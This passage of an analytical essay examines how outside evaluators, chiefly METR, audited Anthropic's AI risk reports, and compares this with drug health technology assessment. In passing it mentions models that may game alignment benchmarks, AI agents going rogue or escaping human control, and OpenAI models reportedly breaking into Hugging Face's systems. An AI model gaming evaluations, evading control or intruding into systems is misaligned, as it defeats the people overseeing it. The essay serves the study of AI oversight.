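Brundage and colleagues say deep access would cover a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the reported results of the company's preferred tests. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true, because a change to the product can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

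Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. They are probably still right that outsiders can't verify much without non-public information.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. An auditor can establish that a company ran a test and reported the score accurately, but whether the score means the model is safe is a matter of scientific judgement,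 on which two honest auditors could disagree.

The objection is much weaker against plain factual claims. Checking whether a filter was switched on, or whether a company counted its survey answers correctly, doesn't require a mature science of risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic include both kinds of question. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what the public was missing. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

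METR's review, published in May, was less favourable. It assessed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models were not at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

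Anthropic had also counted one person's unanswered question as a no in its summary. How much a mistake like this matters depends on who didn't answer. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do a researcher's job, and nine say no and one doesn't reply. Counting the blank as a no barely strengthens the result statistically. If the employees were a random sample, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes would be about 26 percent with ten noes and 28 percent with nine. But the tenth employee may be the one who works most closely with the model, and a yes from that person would change the finding. An outsider could not have spotted the error from Anthropic's summary, in which a blank and a no looked the same.

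METR's more basic complaint about the argument was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but not that AI might greatly speed up research before then. This omission became more important as the year went on.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, largely because of its own evaluations and because no public report had emerged, in the months after the model's release, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Someone who knew only that METR agreed would therefore learn something about the risk but almost nothing about the quality of Anthropic's case. The agreement is also weaker because some of the evidence came after the release and so could not have justified releasing the model.

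METR published two versions of the review. The first, which METR recommends, covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's corrections. Both are worth keeping, because a corrected report makes the original look better than it was, but someone who read only the first version would not know that Anthropic had responded.

In August Anthropic published a new *Risk Report* (2026), and METR reviewed two of its sections under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.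 Anthropic's report also contains Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but can hardly count as an outside check.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's review of the August report's section on automated research drew on much more evidence. It also lets readers compare what a company told the public with what it had written privately.

Anthropic publicly claimed that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the claim to investors, saying that the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) presents the public claim alongside the private version and METR's calculation.

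| Where the statement appeared | What it said about the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, central estimate | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Anthropic's private report, caveat | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR, from one leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

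The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic's best guess was also below 2. But 1.97 and 2 differ by only 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version was more reassuring because it left out Anthropic's uncertainty. Someone who read only that version might have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, without knowing that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2.

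A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy that took effect in July requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The August sentence measured something slightly different. AI could double the pace of a company's research without doubling the rate at which its models improve, for instance if each further improvement was harder to find.

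METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But crossing the threshold still matters, and the public wording suggested that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

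METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it was assessing. By late September, Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering documents around the time of the review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's published figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version, so this interpretation is based on public evidence and isn't a second opinion from someone with inside access.

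### METR's November assessment

METR separately published as much as it could of the data behind its review in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

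Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so its findings about them are based on Anthropic's scores and on what staff said in interviews.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The numerical evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks.

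| Calculation | Recent rate of improvement, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row understates METR's uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. It offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

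METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other changes alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its old level. AI would then have multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2) rather than doubling it.

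Staff gave a far more dramatic figure when asked about their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, as one should with any staff survey, but the two numbers need not conflict. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by

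1 / (1 − s + s/12)

If coding took 55% of the old schedule (s = 0.55), writing code 12 times faster would make the research only about 2 times faster overall, because a researcher would still spend as long as before waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. An evaluator who had only interviewed enthusiastic engineers, without looking at the models' scores, might have thought the company was moving much faster than it was.

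News coverage left out most of this detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's central estimate but omits its restriction to well-specified tasks and its range of 1.3 to 3.

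### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

In a post on X, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended withholding the details. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

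Anthropic's reason is plausible. Detailed figures on how a leading company trains its models would be useful to competitors, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want them published. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular deletion. The deleted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found none that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, which may be the most important claim in the document for forecasting. Mowshowitz regretted this deletion, though he thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all.

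In return, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which parts of the case they can inspect and which they have to take on trust. Without that right, the published benchmark analysis would have looked like the whole argument.

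Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. This is a good reason to show the same material to a second group of evaluators, who could work separately and publish only their conclusions. The public would learn whether the result depended on who reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic's competitors would see no more of it than they do now. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz goes further and backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

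### Embedded evaluators and what other companies allow

On 15 October, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced what it calls employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR received company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

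Giving up the veto is a real concession. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before the announcement, and they wrote that they expected different terms for future work. But the right to redact can have much the same effect as a veto, because sceptics can easily dismiss a conclusion published without its evidence.

Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Checking whether any of these organisations is financially independent requires knowing what other business it does with Anthropic. Hugging Face would bring an unusual perspective because OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July.

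Anthropic had by then joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is broad enough that it would cover both a team working inside the company's offices and a short review of a single chapter, subject to a veto. Anyone checking whether a signatory has kept the promise should therefore ask for its agreement with the evaluator.

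Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR some inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might go rogue inside the companies that build them. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself.

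The terms of three of METR's projects in 2026 show why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

| Project | What METR used | The company's power over publication | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence, no editorial control | None important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
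| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | None made |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

METR had the deepest access in the November project, but that review was published with large redactions because METR had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to remove. The review with the harshest terms was published in full. A company could therefore show an evaluator nothing sensitive in order to get a statement that nothing was redacted.

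Deeper access also creates risks for the company. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Letting evaluators work on a company's own hardware, as Anthropic now does, should reduce that risk, but it also makes it easier for the company to see what the evaluators are looking at.

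### Who chooses the checker, and who pays

METR took no payment for the November assessment and has other funding. In August, it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This makes it less dependent on any one developer than an auditor that relies on fees.

METR depends on developers for access. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and these companies have provided free access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR exists to inform the public about advanced AI, and it would be much less useful if the companies withdrew that access. Even an honest reviewer may soften a sentence or postpone a difficult request to keep a good working relationship.

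Sceptics can also point out that METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in both of its reviews on automated research, despite disliking the argument. METR's defenders can reply that the conclusion may have been right. They can add that METR published the miscounted survey answer, the figure of 1.97 and its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, all of which an auditor beholden to Anthropic would have been reluctant to publish. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed.

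The last of these points is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. A finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before alarms people who worry about AI, but it also appeals to potential investors. The miscounted answer is better evidence because it made nobody look good.

An auditor's loyalties should affect how much a reader trusts its approval, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of a company's claims are sound. An independent auditor approves 90 percent of the sound claims and 20 percent of the unsound ones, so about 82 percent of the claims it approves are sound. A friendly auditor, who wants to be hired again, approves 99 percent of the sound claims and 60 percent of the unsound ones, so about 62 percent of the claims it approves are sound.

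| Auditor | Chance the claim is sound if the auditor approves it | Chance the claim is unsound if the auditor criticises it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 89% |
| Friendly | 62% | 98% |

Approval from the friendly auditor barely raises the odds above the starting 50 percent, but its criticism is more convincing than the independent auditor's because it is more reluctant to criticise. Someone who suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic should therefore give less weight to its agreement that the risk is low and more weight to its complaints about the evidence.

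A company that chooses its own auditor can distort the record even if every auditor is honest, just as it can by choosing which studies to publish. If each of five auditors independently has a 70 percent chance of noticing that a claim is unsound, there is about an 83 percent chance that at least one will miss the problem. A company that could consult all five in private could then hire one who missed it.

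Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and setting standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

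The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues say it is urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditor, so that an auditor could not lose its next job over an unwelcome finding. The developer would still control the building and the records, so the auditor would also need a right of access to them.

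## How health technology assessment tests a manufacturer's claim

Public health systems have long bought products from companies that know more about those products than anyone else and profit from describing them favourably. Many of these systems won't pay the full asking price for a new drug until a public body has worked out how much better it is than existing treatment. That body sets the question, and the manufacturer doesn't choose the reviewers. This process is called health technology assessment (HTA), and it also covers devices, operations and some software.

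### What approval leaves open

A drug needs a regulator's approval before anyone may sell it. IQWiG, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, explains that approval shows a drug works and does more good than harm. Approval doesn't show how the drug compares with the treatments doctors already use.

Suppose a dummy pill relieves pain in 30 of 100 patients, a new painkiller in 55, and an older, cheaper one in 60. The new drug clearly works, so a regulator could reasonably approve it, but a health system would have no reason to pay extra for it.

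In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out HTA for the National Health Service. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what statutory health insurance covers and commissions IQWiG to assess the evidence. About 75 million people have this insurance, according to the G-BA's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026).

The two countries put the question differently. Germany asks how large a drug's added benefit is, and the insurers then negotiate a price with the manufacturer. NICE asks what the benefit costs. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. It then calculates an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

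ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of comparator) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with comparator)

If a drug costs £24,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 1.2 QALYs, its ICER is £20,000 per QALY. If reviewers conclude that it adds only 0.6, the ICER doubles to £40,000. NICE long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the limit of good value and raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 in March 2026, according to Bean, Monteil and Hewitt's *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*.

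### From the question to the decision

The HTA body first fixes the population, comparator and outcomes. The comparator often decides the result, as it did when NICE appraised aripiprazole for schizophrenia in 15- to 17-year-olds. The company compared its drug with olanzapine and reported an ICER of £6,200 per QALY. NICE's committee thought the main comparator should be risperidone. *What is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care* (Carroll, Houten and colleagues, 2017) reports that the final ICERs for aripiprazole as the first treatment were then above £30,000. NICE recommended it as a first treatment only for patients who could not take risperidone.

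In Germany the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) names the comparator, the treatment a new drug must be compared with. Dintsios, Worm and colleagues (2019), in *Different interpretation of additional evidence for HTA by the commissioned HTA body*, call ignoring this comparator a common formal reason for denying an added benefit. A drug without an added benefit generally can't cost more per year than the comparator, and some companies have withdrawn their drugs from Germany as a result.

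The manufacturer then submits its dossier, which in Germany must contain all the relevant data, including everything known about side effects. IQWiG searches trial registers for studies the company has left out. In England the company also submits an economic model, which uses trial results to estimate lifetime costs and QALYs. NICE (2022) sets out the requirements in a manual that it last updated on 31 March 2026.

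An academic team, which NICE calls the external assessment group and describes as independent, then examines the dossier in detail. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, by Carroll, Kaltenthaler and colleagues, found that these teams had re-analysed the company's model in 93 of 100 reports. Some re-analyses corrected errors, others enforced NICE's rules, and others replaced an assumption that the reviewers found doubtful.

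IQWiG rates the size of a drug's added benefit separately from the certainty of the evidence. It can rate the benefit as major, considerable, minor or impossible to quantify, or it can find that the drug has no proven added benefit or is worse than the comparator. It can rate the evidence as proof, an indication or a hint. A "hint of major added benefit" means that the drug might help patients a great deal, but one more trial could overturn the finding. If the rating is "proof of minor added benefit", the gain is small but fairly secure.

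Companies, doctors and patients can comment before the decision, and Germany also holds a hearing. The G-BA often asks IQWiG for a supplementary assessment. Dintsios and colleagues studied 90 of these from 2011 to 2017. More than two-thirds arose because manufacturers had submitted more data at the comment stage, so some companies' first dossiers evidently did not present their whole case.

Germany publishes both the recommendation by IQWiG's scientists and the decision by the G-BA committee, so readers can see where they differ. These 90 cases covered 124 patient groups. IQWiG and the G-BA agreed on whether there was an added benefit in 76 of the groups (61 percent). The G-BA found a benefit that IQWiG had not in 29 groups and rejected one that IQWiG had accepted in 19. The G-BA was more likely to depart from IQWiG where survival was at stake or patients had few alternatives, and the views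 of medical societies also influenced its decisions. These reasons may be legitimate, and because both documents are public, anyone can dispute them.

NICE's committees publish their reasoning too, but companies can mark material as confidential. Under NICE's *Developing the guidance*, other participants may discuss confidential documents only with people who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the committee papers clearly mark the confidential information.

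### Paying while the evidence comes in

A committee can also delay its final decision. England's Cancer Drugs Fund pays for promising cancer drugs while their makers collect more data, and a similar fund does the same for other medicines. NICE then appraises each drug again and decides whether the health service should keep paying for it.

The German decision on liposuction for lipoedema, a painful build-up of fat that affects almost only women, shows the full sequence. The available studies were poor. The G-BA allowed insurers to cover the operation temporarily for the most severe stage of the disease and started its own randomised trial, LIPLEG, in patients at all three stages. After 12 months, patients who had the operation had clearly more relief than those who received standard treatment, such as compression. In July 2025 the G-BA extended coverage to every stage, subject to conditions.

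The G-BA had 13 trials of this kind under way and five in preparation. Bernhard van Treeck, who chairs the responsible subcommittee, argues in the annual report that this can't become the rule, because the makers of medical devices should pay to prove their own products' worth. He wants the law changed to make that clear.

Reassessment changes few verdicts. *Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors* followed 20 cancer drugs used for 33 purposes in Germany. The G-BA at first found no added benefit for 52 percent of those uses. By 2020 the share was 46 percent, a net change of about two uses out of 33.

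### How GRADE rates certainty

IQWiG uses its own three levels of certainty. The most widely used system elsewhere is GRADE, which the World Health Organization uses for its recommendations and NICE uses for its clinical guidelines. GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because a trial may provide good evidence that a drug prevents strokes but poor evidence on whether it prolongs life.

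| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but may be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while studies that only observe patients normally start at low because the people who chose a treatment may differ from those who didn't. Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons, by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one.

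| Reason | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies, such as staff who knew which patients got the drug |
| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree for no apparent reason |
| Indirectness | The wrong patients, comparator or outcome for the question |
| Imprecision | So few patients or events that the result could be mostly luck |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing |

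Reviewers can also mark observational evidence up, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

Suppose a company runs one randomised trial of a cancer drug, in which the doctors who measured the tumours knew which patients had received it. Tumours shrank, and the company claims that patients will live longer. Under GRADE, the evidence for that claim starts at high, then drops one level for risk of bias and another because shrinkage is an indirect measure of survival, so it ends at low. Two reviewers can still reach different ratings, since each has to judge how serious a flaw is. But each must write down the reason for each judgement, so a reader can see exactly where they disagree with a reviewer.

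### The EU's joint assessments

Until recently, a manufacturer selling across Europe had to defend much the same evidence before each country's HTA body. Since January 2025, EU countries have jointly assessed the clinical evidence for new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. Pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice* describes how each country specifies the comparisons it needs and the EU combines them into a single scope that the manufacturer's dossier must address. The report that follows covers the drug's effects relative to the comparators and how certain those effects are. It doesn't declare an added benefit or recommend a price, which remain national decisions.

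The work started slowly, and by late June 2026 the countries had completed only one of the 18 assessments they had begun. Three had stopped early and 14 were still under way (Barbuto, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, 2026). The completed assessment covered tovorafenib, a treatment for a type of brain tumour in children. Ireland's assessment body led it, with IQWiG as co-assessor (NCPE, *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation*, 2026). Member states endorsed the report on 30 April, and the Commission published it on 9 June (European Commission, *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)*, 2026).

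Becaris Publishing lists four documents in the publication: the report, a summary, the company's dossier, and the comments on factual accuracy with the assessors' replies. Someone who doubts the assessment can therefore read the company's own case and see what was disputed.

Two more reports, on treatments for small cell lung cancer, followed in July, bringing the total to three. Beneluxa (2026), a group of countries that cooperate on drug policy, welcomed all three that month. Ireland has since used a joint report in a national assessment for the first time. NCPE, the Irish body, found that the report broadened the evidence available for a rapid review. Three reports are too few to show whether joint work makes assessments better or quicker.

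They will face a hard problem with drugs tested in single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Tovorafenib's main trial had this design. *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* looked at 123 German assessments of 65 products with such evidence and found that 64 percent ended with no proof of added benefit. In another 30 percent, the G-BA accepted a benefit but could not quantify it.

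### How manufacturers' claims fare

German manufacturers have to state in the dossier how large a benefit they claim, so researchers can count how often the G-BA agrees. Wolff, Ebbecke and colleagues (2022), who work for a consultancy, report in *The Influence of the Claimed Benefit Versus the Given Benefit* that the G-BA did not confirm the claim in 68 percent of procedures. They also examined 381 procedures in which the manufacturer claimed the same benefit for all patient groups and the G-BA reached the same decision for all of them. The G-BA confirmed 75 of those claims, downgraded 304 and upgraded two.

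If a company claims a major benefit and the G-BA finds a considerable one, the claim counts as downgraded even though the drug is a real advance. These figures therefore don't mean that two-thirds of new drugs are no better than old ones. Other counts are much more favorable to the industry.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Procedures in which the G-BA confirmed the claimed benefit (Wolff and colleagues) | 32% |
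| The same, among the 381 selected procedures, including the two upgrades | 20% |
| Drugs with an added benefit, 2011–2024 (vfa) | 57% |
| Assessments with an added benefit, to November 2023 (Wehage and colleagues) | 58% |
| Patient groups with an added benefit, to November 2023 (Wehage and colleagues) | 41% |

The 57 percent comes from *AMNOG*, a fact sheet on 464 drugs by vfa, the German association of research-based drug makers. Only 3 percent of the drugs reached the top category. *AMNOG Benefit Assessment in Germany*, by Wehage, Löpmeier-Röh and colleagues, covers 944 assessments. Its two figures differ because a drug that helps one of three patient groups counts as a success in the tally of assessments, but as one success and two failures in the tally of groups.

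In the assessments that Dintsios and colleagues studied, IQWiG gave almost 85 percent of its "no added benefit" verdicts for formal reasons, such as a missing comparison. Most of the claims that received this verdict were therefore unsupported rather than shown to be false.

A company that expects its drug's benefit to be rated "minor" has little to lose by claiming "considerable". Wolff and colleagues found an average negotiated discount of 17.9 percent after a downgrade and 10.2 percent after a confirmed claim. Most of that gap presumably arises because downgraded drugs tend to have smaller benefits. Among drugs that ended up with the same rating, the discount was only slightly higher after a downgrade.

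NICE's reviewers change companies' figures substantially. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (Ball, Levine and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 uses of cancer drugs that agencies in England, Canada and Australia had all assessed. The table gives averages for the two agencies that published their re-analyses, with costs in US dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

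| Agency | Extra QALYs: company | Extra QALYs: after re-analysis | Cost per QALY: company | Cost per QALY: after re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 1.17 | 0.68 | $66,000 | $113,000 |
| CADTH (Canada) | 1.30 | 0.78 | $110,000 | $201,000 |

After re-analysis, the average estimated health gain fell by about two-fifths in both countries. The reviewers most often objected to how companies had projected survival after the trial ended. A trial may follow patients for two years, while the model has to estimate outcomes over 20, so slightly more optimistic assumptions about survival can greatly overstate the health gain.

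The reviewers may be too harsh, rather than the companies too hopeful. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* reports the same pattern in Canada but argues that this explanation is unlikely, because different academics with no stake in the result review each drug and the differences are nearly always in the same direction. That argument would fail if the reviewers had all learned the same cautious habits, but it does rule out one severe reviewer as the cause.

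Committees have tended to side with the independent reviewers. For *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) asked its members about 112 completed NICE evaluations. The committee's figure was clear in 78 of them, and in 46 of those it was closer to the reviewers' estimate than to the company's. The share rose from 55 to 70 percent in a year. ABPI takes this as a sign that committees are becoming too averse to risk, but more optimistic company submissions would produce the same trend.

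Review can find problems even in claims that look safe. Carroll, Houten and colleagues found 26 NICE appraisals from 2009 to 2016 in which every figure the company presented was below £10,000 per QALY, far inside the limit. NICE was considering a fast track for such drugs. Its committees had accepted 19 at the first meeting but provisionally refused the other seven. They eventually recommended all seven, but three for fewer patients than the company had wanted. A fast track that accepted the company's figure without checking it would have missed those restrictions, including the one on aripiprazole.

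Close scrutiny rarely ends in refusal. A committee can instead restrict which patients qualify, and a company can lower its price. NICE recommended 94 percent of the cancer treatments in the study by Ball and colleagues, even though re-analysis had raised the average cost per QALY by about 70 percent.

### The trials nobody saw

A dossier that omits trials can mislead even the best reviewers. Researchers can measure this problem in medicine because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results. The FDA's files therefore show how many trials there were, and researchers can compare them with the trials published in medical journals.

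Erick Turner and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive and 36 negative or questionable.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

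A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, or 94 percent, when the true share was 51 percent. The published trials also made the drugs' effect look about a third larger than it was. In the FDA's data, the drugs did generally work better than a placebo, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect.

Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, seven were reported accurately in journals, six were unpublished and two were published as if they were positive. Reporting had improved a good deal, but more than half of these trials were still unpublished or misreported.

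IQWiG had the same problem with reboxetine, an antidepressant that had been on the German market since 1997 and belonged to Pfizer by the time of the assessment. It asked Pfizer for a full list of its trials, which the company at first did not provide. In its preliminary report, IQWiG refused to recognise any benefit because too much evidence was missing, and Pfizer then handed over most of the data. IQWiG's researchers reported in the *BMJ* in 2010 that data on 74 percent of the patients had never been published. All the trials together showed that reboxetine was no better than a placebo and worse than other common antidepressants, although the published trials had made it look useful. It also had more side effects than the published trials had suggested.

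IQWiG's refusal to give a favourable verdict while evidence was missing led Pfizer to release unpublished trials. If IQWiG had relied on the published trials alone, it would have given Pfizer no reason to release the rest.

Medicine's main preventive measure is registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. The entry includes the primary outcome, which is the main result by which the trial will be judged. Registration reveals when a trial has gone unpublished and stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. A researcher who tested a useless drug on ten independent outcomes would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one statistically significant result, and without registration could present it as the main one.

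In a 2015 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after trial registration was introduced, only two (8 percent) did.

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. The trials were publicly funded, so the study is weaker evidence about what drug companies did. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop, but the comparison can't show how much.

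### Apps and diagnostic software

Assessors have less evidence to work with when the product is software, because software changes often and many of its makers are small firms that have never run a trial. NICE responded in 2018 with an evidence standards framework for digital health products, and extended it to cover AI in 2022. Under the framework, products that could do more harm need more evidence. The requirements are lowest for systems that only save staff time, higher for apps that give health advice, and highest for software that diagnoses or treats patients. To meet the standards, a company also has to say how it will monitor performance once the product is in use. However, the framework is only guidance for developers and buyers, and a product can be sold without NICE's agreement.

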